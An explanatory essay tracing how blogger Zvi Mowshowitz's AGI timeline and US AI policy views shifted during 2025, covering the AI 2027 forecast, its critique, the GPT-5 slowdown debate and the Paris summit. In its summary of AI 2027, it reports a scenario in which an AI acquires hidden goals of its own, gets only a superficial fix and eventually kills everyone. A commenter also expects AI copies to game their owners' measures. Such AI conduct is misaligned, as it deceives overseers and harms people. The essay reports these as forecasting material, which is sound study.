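# How Zvi Mowshowitz's AI timelines and policy views shifted over 2025

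## Mowshowitz's starting point and the AI 2027 forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which follows the progress, safety and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The blog centers on a numbered weekly roundup of AI news, with longer posts on single subjects in between. Within about ten days in April 2025, Mowshowitz published the roundup *AI #111*, a review of Meta's Llama 4 models, posts on OpenAI and on Google's safety plan, a general monthly roundup, and two posts on a forecast called AI 2027. In many posts, Mowshowitz quotes someone else and responds point by point. The posts therefore contain fairly few standalone predictions, but they provide a detailed, dated record of what Mowshowitz agreed and disagreed with during 2025 on when advanced AI might arrive, what the Trump administration would do about it, and which companies and laws would matter.

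Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all of that work. Definitions of AGI vary. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, uses a demanding one that requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

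A person's timeline is an estimate of when such a milestone will arrive. Forecasters usually give the median, the date by which they think the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, but sometimes give the mode, the single most likely date. These can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster gives AGI only a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

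### Expectations in early 2025

The heads of the leading AI companies began 2025 with short AGI timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, had strongly impressed people inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a timeline of three to five years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave one of two to three.

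Mowshowitz's posts on AI 2027 give no comparable year for AGI. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, from June 2025, closes with a statement of views made expressly "without making any claims about what the pace of all this is". (Mowshowitz's estimate of 2031 belongs to the later argument over GPT-5.) Without a starting year, the shift over the first half of 2025 can't be measured in years, but its direction is clear enough, since the June essay describes progress as "a bit slower than we would have expected six months ago". In April, Mowshowitz was slightly more optimistic than the scenario's lead author about what AI agents would manage in the near term, and added that agents had so far been a disappointment.

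### How the scenario works

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, that forecast held up well enough that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo broke with the company in mid-2024 and that the AI Futures Project followed, with Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, among its members.

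The scenario runs month by month and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In 2025 AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, are expensive and unreliable, but many firms find uses for them. OpenBrain builds enormous datacentres. In early 2026 its agents take over much of the coding. During 2027 they also take over the research, and progress becomes self-reinforcing because each generation of AI helps design the next.

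Kokotajlo gave rough estimates of the speedup from these steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI that codes better than any human would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, but overall progress only about two and a half times as fast, because the supply of computing power (compute) would not speed up to match. A superhuman AI researcher would raise the algorithmic multiplier to about 25, and superintelligent researchers would raise it further. In mid-2027 OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI has goals of its own, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company rolls back to a safer design and humans keep control. In the other, it fixes the problem only superficially and the AI eventually kills everyone.

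AI 2027 based its dates on a statistical model. The main input came from METR, an organisation that measures AI by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated rate of success. METR had found that this length doubles at a steady pace, but AI 2027 gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *d*, all the doublings together take *d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which adds up to 10*d*. With a first doubling of four and a half months, about the figure AI 2027 used at the time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whereas with a constant doubling time it would always remain finite.

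Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the emphasis on self-improvement was one of the things the scenario got right. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he also warned readers not to treat the scenario's dates as the expected ones, because the most likely single story ends in 2027 but the median was around 2030 or 2031. Alexander told Patel that events had only about a 20% chance of moving as fast as in the scenario.

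### Mowshowitz's response in April

Mowshowitz had ties to AI 2027 that are relevant to weighing the strong praise in the April posts. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, Mowshowitz had ranked the project first among the charities in its round. Mowshowitz had also played a wargame version of the scenario and sent minor notes on the website before publication. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists Mowshowitz among the possible judges of a bet, due in April 2028, on whether the scenario will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier one.

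The first of the two posts went through Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Patel mainly doubted that adding more minds would speed up progress proportionally. He pointed out that the core research teams at AI companies are small, and that even if one Napoleon is worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons are not worth 400,000. Kokotajlo replied that the forecast already assumed steeply diminishing returns to extra researchers, and that the gains would come from speed of thought and from research taste, the judgment of which experiments deserve the compute. Mowshowitz found this convincing and thought broad scepticism on the point bizarre. But he didn't estimate how much compute would limit progress, and Kokotajlo's own figures, which cut the fivefold speedup in half, imply that the limit is substantial. This objection seems the least settled of those Patel raised.

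Patel granted, for argument's sake, that the AIs would share their owners' goals, but still expected them to need a long time to learn how to run a vast enterprise made up of copies. Kokotajlo answered that AIs thinking much faster than humans would work this out in little calendar time. Mowshowitz went further than Kokotajlo and held that the difficulty would hardly arise. He argued that most of the inefficiency of human bureaucracy comes from people not trusting one another and wanting different things. A workforce of trusted copies would not have that problem, and at worst could imitate existing human institutions.

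Patel also argued that discovery depends more on tinkering in the physical world and on culture built up over generations than on raw intelligence. Mowshowitz called this "intelligence denialism" and argued that humans relied on culture because individuals lacked the memory, lifespan and brainpower to do without it, and that an AI could in any case go through cultural learning far faster. By the same reasoning, Mowshowitz thought it strange not to expect rapid progress in robotics once superintelligence existed, even if it was slower than in the scenario. Patel guessed that a self-sufficient robot economy would take ten years to build.

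Mowshowitz found the scenario too cautious in some places. Its AIs often copy human methods when they could probably invent better ones, and Mowshowitz thought a determined effort could give AIs good research taste sooner than the scenario predicts. Mowshowitz was more critical of the hopeful ending, in which a single pause and rollback saves humanity only because of some lucky assumptions. Mowshowitz also thought Alexander, who put the chance of catastrophe near 20% compared with Kokotajlo's 70%, was relying too much on AI turning out well by default. Finally, Mowshowitz doubted that the current executive leadership in Washington would listen to calmer officials in the national security services.

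Mowshowitz left a full list of disagreements with the scenario for later, citing lack of time, and wrote that it might become a third post. His second post, a day later, collected other people's reactions, starting with Kevin Roose's in *The New York Times*. A commenter on that post, who had read an early draft of the scenario, found the story unbelievable from June 2027 onward. The commenter expected that humans would still do better than AI by then at tasks of a week or longer, because feedback on such tasks comes slowly, experiments on them use a lot of compute, and teams of AI copies would learn to game whatever measure their owners set. This objection is more specific than any of Patel's, and it concerns the quantity on which the statistical model depends.

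### The argument over the model in June

Mowshowitz discussed that quantity two months later, in a section-by-section response to a long critique of the timelines model by a physicist who writes under the name Titotal. He thanked Titotal for the substance, objected to the tone, and accepted several of the criticisms.

One criticism was that the forecast ignored uncertainty in the starting time horizon and the 10% rate of shortening. It fixed both at single values, though its output depends heavily on the rate. When Titotal entered an absurd starting horizon of fifteen nanoseconds, the model still gave a 5.8% chance of superhuman coders within 2025. Mowshowitz agreed that the test exposed a fault, and proposed that the self-reinforcing effects should begin only once AI can handle tasks several minutes long. Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied algorithmic progress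 was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, believed the figure was between 3% and 30%. Mowshowitz accepted this criticism too, and concluded that people should expect less help from AI in the period before full coding automation.

The second version of the model was supposed to start from the date when AI would reach the top of the scale on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Titotal found in the code that the forecasters had set that date by judgment and that the calculation did not use the curve fitted to the test results. Mowshowitz defended the practice, provided the forecasters disclosed it, but thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early.

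Titotal and Mowshowitz disagreed about the shape of the curve. Titotal pointed out that METR's graph had only eleven data points, which fit many curves that imply very different futures, and saw little reason to favour the one that bends upward. Mowshowitz's reason to favour it was conceptual. He argued that a worker who can reliably sustain a project for one year has already solved most of the difficulties of sustaining one for two, and that an AI does not age or change its priorities along the way. Accumulated errors could still stop an AI, unless it can notice and recover from them. The argument is plausible for long tasks, but it does not establish the task length at which further gains become easier, and Mowshowitz listed both the onset and the strength of the effect as unknown.

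Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms changed "only the price" and left the fundamental findings standing. His baseline future still looked very much like AI 2027, though he put a lot of probability on other courses and thought the pace would probably be slower than AI 2027 forecast. A defender of Titotal could fairly reply that the critique was entirely about the "price". Mowshowitz partly conceded this by adding that the difference between 2028 and 2029 matters a great deal, and that 2035 would matter even more. The economist Tyler Cowen had instead concluded that such forecasts belong in journals with formal peer review. Mowshowitz answered that a public critique, followed by corrections to AI 2027, was peer review working as it should.

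Lifland had already corrected the model after seeing a draft of the critique. Mowshowitz noted that the new estimates were generally a year or two later, which he attributed partly to technical changes and partly to somewhat disappointing AI releases that spring.

### The authors' changing dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives a dated history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. The table combines that history with the figures in the group's first-quarter update. AGI has the demanding definition given above. Automated Coder is an earlier milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

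| Milestone (median date) | Forecaster | April 2025 | July–August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | First-quarter update, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | end of 2029 | about 2030 | December 2030 | about 1.5 years sooner |
| AGI | Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 | about 1.5 years sooner |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | – | – | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
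| Automated Coder | Lifland | – | – | – | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Neither forecaster had a median of 2027 when the scenario appeared. Kokotajlo had held that median since late 2022, including when drafting began in January 2024, but gave it up in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland explained in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50) that by then 2027 was close to the team's modal year. AI 2027 included a front-page footnote saying that its authors' medians were somewhat later.

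Mowshowitz wrongly wrote in June that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 because of events since AI 2027 was published. The AI Futures Project's record shows that the move came before publication. The error doesn't affect the argument with Titotal, but it makes an old revision look like new evidence of a slowdown. The revisions after publication came in July, when Lifland moved to 2033, and in August, when Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029.

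Newspapers made a much larger version of the same mistake at the turn of the year. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, whose website showed results for Lifland's settings by default. Reporters compared those results with the year in the scenario's title. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s and that 2034 was the new date for superintelligence. That compares a mode with the output of a model run on median settings, and attributes the more cautious Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The headline is also wrong, since the article states that the update contains no date for humanity's destruction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group had thought 2027 likely, and later wrongly called it their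 central estimate.

The AI Futures Project complained of similar errors in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, while admitting that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half, whereas the press coverage implied a delay of up to seven years.

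The direction reversed in the first-quarter update of 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that AI coding had advanced faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a human three years to tasks that take one year.

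In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a method that does not depend on time horizons. The method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. Estimates based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. The group said that all its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

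The same update put actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. This fits well with Mowshowitz's view in June 2025 that AI 2027 had the general course right but moved too fast. It is harder to say whether he was also right that the authors' own forecasts were too fast, because their median dates were already later than the scenario's, and by mid-2026 Kokotajlo again expected full coding automation in about 2028.

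## GPT-5 and the claim that AI progress had slowed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two months after Mowshowitz's exchange with Titotal. Sam Altman had called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI", and many users expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on other recent models, and its launch was messy. Within two weeks, people were citing the disappointing release as evidence that AI progress as a whole was slowing down.

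### The case for a slowdown

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on problems too unlike their training data. Two days after GPT-5's release, Marcus (2025) wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that the model was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning xAI's Grok 4, and did worse than Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test. He allowed that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but said it still hallucinated and had trouble following the rules of chess. Marcus attributed these failures to the weakness he had long described, citing a new Arizona State University study that found that models' step-by-step reasoning breaks down outside their training data. He concluded that larger models would not fix this and that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to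 AGI".

*Is AI hitting a wall?*, a *Financial Times* article by Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), reported that AI companies had used up the free training data on the internet and were also short of computing power. It quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared the moment to the 1980s, when AI failed to earn a return and investors pulled out. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whose team had tested GPT-5 on a range of tasks, found that it performed in the middle tier but was cheap and fast. Kapoor also pointed out that AI companies were sending engineers to help clients use their models, and thought they wouldn't bother if they expected to automate all human work soon.

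In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport thought GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine", better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that executives had largely stopped talking about AGI, and that Altman now called it "not a super-useful term". That change is weak evidence about the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, for example, told Goldman that Altman's new language was a way to avoid regulation.

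Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went furthest, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This is a much stronger claim than Marcus's argument that one method would not produce AGI.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a reasoning model, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Mowshowitz considered r1 a good model but still substantially behind the best American ones. In August, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he argued that the errors that had made people overrate r1 were making them underrate GPT-5.

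One error was about how much the models cost to train. A widely repeated figure of six million dollars covered only the final training run of the model underlying r1, so DeepSeek seemed to have achieved a great deal with very little money. People made the opposite mistake with GPT-5. They assumed that OpenAI had used far more computing power on it than on earlier models, and judged the results a poor return on a huge investment.

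First impressions also differed. DeepSeek offered a clean, free app that showed the model's reasoning, which most users had never seen. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with tight usage limits and withdrew older models without warning. The router, which decides whether a question goes to a fast version of the model or a slower, more careful one, was also faulty. As a result, many people judged GPT-5 by its weaker versions. The complaints that spread furthest came from users who missed the flattering manner of an older model, GPT-4o, and had little to do with GPT-5's capabilities.

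r1 appeared when reasoning models were new and a little extra computing power produced a large improvement. GPT-5 appeared right after a release from Anthropic, when OpenAI had already published its most striking recent advances. The name also made GPT-5 look less impressive by inviting comparison with the leap to GPT-4. Mowshowitz quoted a commentator who thought OpenAI should have given the name to o3, released in April.

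The comparison explains well why people might have misjudged GPT-5, but Mowshowitz needed evidence about the model itself to show that they did. One item on his list is particularly weak, because he took stock market investors' calm after GPT-5 as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though he had dismissed their alarm over r1 as ignorance.

### Where the gains since GPT-4 had gone

The better evidence against a slowdown is that OpenAI had already released most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 in earlier models. Only one notable model, GPT-3.5, came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its competitors released many more. Users who already had o3 saw only the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. Mowshowitz quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 alone than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

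The journalist Garrison Lovely made the same case with figures in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. Gains were smaller on some older tests, mainly because GPT-4 had left little room for improvement. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 about 93%.

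METR's time horizons avoid that ceiling. METR estimated that GPT-3 had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a person nine seconds. The equivalent task length was five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled about 5.1 times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or once every 6.7 months. It then doubled about 4.8 times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or once every 6.1 months, which is a slight acceleration. Lovely also noted METR's findings that AI tools can slow programmers down and that code which passes automated tests often needs much more work. So the figures refute a stall in what models can do on tests, but are weaker evidence of how useful the models had become.

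Mowshowitz's other main point was that OpenAI had built GPT-5 for efficiency. Altman said the company could have made "another giant model", but it was short of processors and could not have served everyone who wanted it. OpenAI instead aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. By Lovely's figures, processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. If GPT-5 was not much of an attempt at scaling up, its modest gains are weak evidence of what scaling up would achieve.

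Marcus rejected this. He insisted on X that GPT-5 must be larger than GPT-4, and added that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale, that would suggest scaling was no longer worthwhile. Mowshowitz largely granted the second point, writing that increasing model size alone had "lost steam" relative to other methods because of its cost. He thought this was already clear from o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. He and Marcus mostly agreed about size, but they disagreed about whether other methods, such as longer reasoning, could sustain progress.

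Arguing against the *Financial Times*, Mowshowitz said its best evidence was Altman's remark to reporters that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better". He took this to mean that casual conversation has little room for improvement, since Altman had also said that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz also saw no conflict between selling products and pursuing AGI. That seems right if AGI is several years away, because an engineer who helps clients today can repay the cost long before then. Kapoor's observation is harder to reconcile with a company that expects AGI within a year.

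The newspaper also weakened its case by cutting short a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It first printed only his remark that people would naturally focus on applications over "abstract ideas like AGI". After he complained, it added his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

### The September estimate

Mowshowitz gave his own dates for AGI on 9 September, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. The post responded to Krishnan and to an essay by Marcus in *The New York Times*. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to treat full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible. He would not rule out 2027, but he would give large odds against it. He could see someone defending a median as early as 2028, or a median of 2040 or later if they doubted that anything like current methods would work.

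Mowshowitz said that if forced to choose a year for AGI, as typically defined, he would pick 2031. He had not put much effort into the estimate and said he would have no right to be surprised if AGI arrived in 2028 or took much longer. He thought it was a large mistake to be nearly certain either that AGI won't arrive within five years or that it will arrive within fifteen.

GPT-5 affected this view a little. Mowshowitz wrote that Krishnan would be right if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, given what the model showed about OpenAI's near-term work. But he thought Krishnan was plainly wrong for periods that matter to policy.

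He also disagreed with Anthropic, whose timeline he thought too short. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had said on 31 August that "powerful AI", the company's preferred term, was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026 and running in many copies in 2027. Mowshowitz said that he did not believe this and would be very surprised if it happened, but that no one could rule it out. This is slightly at odds with his treatment of AGI in 2026 as a practical impossibility. A difference in meaning between the two terms may explain this, but Mowshowitz did not say so.

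Mowshowitz discounted Anthropic partly because of Dario Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within twelve. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that he would bet against it. By September he estimated that AI wrote about 40% of the code generated and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. He still marked himself down for hedging too much in March on what he thought had been an easy bet. He concluded that he should give Anthropic's projections less weight, mainly on how quickly people adopt AI and to a lesser extent on what it can do.

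The commenter niplav objected that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or code everywhere, so the forecast was imprecise but not necessarily false. Mowshowitz softened his view around the turn of the year, when he expected the prediction to come true much less than a year late. That would make it far better than forecasts that had placed the milestone years away.

### How far Mowshowitz and Marcus disagreed

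Marcus's essay called AGI's arrival by 2027 "remote" but did not say when he expected it. On X, he told the forecaster Peter Wildeford that he could nearly agree to a range of 8 to 15 years, and that four years seemed "awfully unlikely". Mowshowitz read this as a median of about 2036 and called it a highly reasonable position. But he thought a reader of the *Times* would never guess that Marcus expected machines as capable as people in roughly a decade. Mowshowitz also thought that a date that soon made preparation urgent.

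This is persuasive about the dates, because the five-year gap between 2031 and 2036 is small compared with the uncertainty Mowshowitz admitted in his own estimate. He was less fair about 2027. He accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, arguing that "by 2027" means before 2027 begins. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that the phrase normally means by the end of that year. On that reading, Marcus largely agreed with Mowshowitz, who also thought AGI in 2027 was very unlikely.

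Mowshowitz's objections to the essay's examples were stronger. Marcus had written that GPT-5 could not count reliably and gave absurd answers to old riddles. Mowshowitz replied that the counting failure came from a single trick question, and that the riddles were altered versions of famous ones, designed to make the model give the familiar answer. Such cases show a weakness that fits Marcus's theory, but they are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

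### Forecasts of the maths olympiad

Mowshowitz used the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, as a warning against confident long timelines. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had collected estimates of the chance that this would happen by 2025. Specialists in the field estimated 8.6%, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, estimated 2.3%.

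Mowshowitz acknowledged that a well-calibrated forecaster can still see a 2.3% event occur, but the same groups had also underestimated progress on three other tests. The specialists had given a 21.4% chance to the results AI achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 43.5% and 20.1% for the reading test QuALITY. The four errors are not independent, since the same advances in language models were behind all of them, but they do suggest that both groups tended to expect little change. Mowshowitz compared this tendency to consulting a rock with the words "nothing ever changes" on it.

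Cautious forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do on well-defined problems like those in the olympiad, while Amodei, an optimist, overestimated how soon people would put it to work.

### Greenblatt and Ruthenis

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Mowshowitz that AI had not hit a wall, but he changed his forecast considerably more than Mowshowitz did. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210, though much of the speedup may have come from a single jump with o3. At the start of the year, he had thought progress might be faster still, with horizons reaching eight hours by the time of GPT-5. That did not happen, which was evidence against the quickest scenarios even though progress was above trend.

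Greenblatt now thought full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as before. He lowered his probability of it happening by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He reasoned that AI would first have to become 80% reliable at month-long tasks. To reach that point by the start of 2028, the length of tasks AI could complete at that reliability would have to double every 96 days, but he expected each doubling to take about 170 days. After that, he expected it to take at least another year, and probably more, before AI could take over research engineering.

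Mowshowitz had endorsed the view that GPT-5 was "not much of an update" in either direction. Greenblatt's figures suggest that it should have been a larger update for anyone who had taken very short timelines seriously. Greenblatt says, in a passage quoted approvingly in the September post, that the chance of AGI within three years is the part of a forecast that matters most for deciding what to do. The figures do not undermine the 2031 estimate, which already assumed that AGI before 2028 was unlikely.

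Thane Ruthenis raised a deeper objection in the comments on the September post. Ruthenis called rapid AI progress indisputable but was "more sure of LLMs [large language models] not scaling to AGI than ever". After months of using o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, Ruthenis had found them worse than expected at acting independently and at understanding what they were doing. Ruthenis compared LLMs with Cyc, a decades-long project to build intelligence by entering millions of facts and rules by hand. Ruthenis thought either approach could closely imitate general intelligence with unlimited computing power, but expected the imitation to fall short with the power actually available.

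Mowshowitz's trend lines don't resolve this doubt, because an imitation could improve steadily for years and then stop. His range allows for it, since he accepted medians beyond 2040 for people who share the doubt. Nesov replied that the olympiad results made it hard to rule out language models at their present scale. He thought the clearest gap was continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, and that nobody knew how hard it would be to add. Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform or destroy the world, so the two were closer on whether to prepare than on what counts as AGI.

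### From October to the end of the year

The argument returned in October, when Andrej Karpathy, a former head of self-driving research at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He also said that the "year of agents" would really be a decade. Willison (2025) pointed out that by "agent" Karpathy meant something close to an employee or intern, which is a high standard.

Mowshowitz agreed with Karpathy in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that it was premature to call 2025 the year of the agent, and suggested 2026 instead. He also accepted Karpathy's experience of coding with AI as evidence for longer timelines. Karpathy had found that the models kept trying to replace his unusual design with the standard one and were of little use outside routine code. But Mowshowitz found it strange to expect the next ten years of AI to resemble the last ten, given that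 investment had grown and AI was already helping with AI research.

By then most of the people he followed expected AGI in 4 to 10 years, and the AI 2027 forecast had moved to about 2029. He thought forecasting ought to work this way, and that anyone who had held a very aggressive timeline six months or a year earlier should have lengthened it. He also repeated the point he had made about Marcus, that ten years is not a long time to prepare.

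Mowshowitz next moved back towards shorter timelines. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Is The Best Model Available*, he wrote that the two models had led him to reverse "some of my moves earlier this year towards longer timelines". He did not give a revised year. He also gently criticised the AI 2027 team for waiting for METR's measurement before updating their timelines.

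Mowshowitz relied heavily on users' reactions, though he admitted that his followers were a biased sample. Benchmarks showed a smaller improvement than those reactions suggested. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the model as second at its release on an index that combines many tests, one point behind Gemini 3 Pro. Programmers noticed a bigger change than that ranking suggests. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, where a small improvement suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable.

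In late December Mowshowitz still considered GPT-5 a clear upgrade that had fallen short of its hype. For 2026 he expected rapid model releases and large improvements in agents, for coding and other tasks, and thought AI would probably be a major topic in the US midterm elections. He did not expect "High Weirdness", his term for profound upheaval caused by AI, that year, but did not rule it out. Around New Year he moved his median for that upheaval from 2029 to about 2030, because events in 2025 had on balance pointed to a slightly later date. This milestone is vaguer than AGI, so the 2030 figure does not replace his 2031 figure for AGI.

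Marcus ended the year with a similar near-term forecast but a different explanation. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027 and wrote that many would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns.

Progress in 2026 has shown that AI had not hit a wall in August 2025. Epoch AI now ranks Opus 4.5 only 61st of 240 models, and on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark it scores 5%, while the best model scores 100%. 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2026 many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This doesn't yet settle whether 2031 was a good estimate, but Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI now looks much weaker than Mowshowitz's refusal to rule it out.

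## Federal AI policy under Trump

Donald Trump won the November 2024 election after promising to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Mowshowitz most valued the parts of that order that made companies report on their largest models and built up the government's expertise. In the week after the election, he saw some grounds for hope. He thought Trump and Vance were decisive and had changed their minds before, and that a Republican president might win support from both parties for safety measures, much as Nixon could open relations with China. Elon Musk took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, though Mowshowitz expected others to keep him away from real power.

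As the transition went on, Mowshowitz named specific tests of Trump's AI policy. If Trump repealed Biden's order without keeping its core provisions, things would look "rather grim", and closing the AI Safety Institute, which tested new models before release, would be just as bad. He also planned to watch whether Trump restricted skilled immigration or put tariffs on the processors that run AI, since either would suggest that winning at AI was not a real priority.

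The same month, Mowshowitz responded to the policy writer Dean Ball, who wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI, known as preemption. Mowshowitz said he would love preemption from a Congress that was itself dealing with the problem, but he objected to blocking state laws without putting anything in their place.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. Three days later he signed his own, which, as Parvini (2025) reported, targeted policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". Mowshowitz had seen several claims that the reporting requirement would lapse. If it did, he wrote, he would consider the case for leaving AI to the federal government "definitively tested and found incorrect". More encouragingly, the administration moved quickly to speed up energy projects and did not immediately repeal Biden's last-minute "diffusion" rules on which countries could buy advanced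 AI chips. In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz had described those rules as an attempt to actually stop China from getting the computing power it needs.

### The Paris summit

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including China's met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz thought these summits were perhaps the most promising route to international coordination. France hosted the third in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement covered jobs, market concentration and linguistic diversity, but left out catastrophic risks and the commitments companies had made at earlier summits.

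The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. The British government said the statement did not sufficiently address national security, which Mowshowitz thought was the right reason to refuse. But in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he wrote that the American delegation had demanded the removal of language on serious risks and then rejected the statement over its talk of inclusion.

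Vice President Vance told the summit that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised an action plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and suggested that large companies asked for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. Mowshowitz called this suggestion a lie. He wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all publicly opposed the relevant regulations and were even more hostile in private, though readers cannot check the claim about private hostility. Vance also said AI would never replace human beings, and Mowshowitz pointed out that it was already replacing translators.

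Mowshowitz had tried to write that the summits could still recover, but concluded he could no longer believe it. That left the voluntary safety frameworks of the major Western AI companies. He thought such commitments could work if there were few companies, all of them cooperated, outsiders could see what they were doing, and the government would step in when something went wrong, but only the first condition more or less held. He still hoped Vance would change his mind again, and was highly confident that some people in the administration disagreed with the speech.

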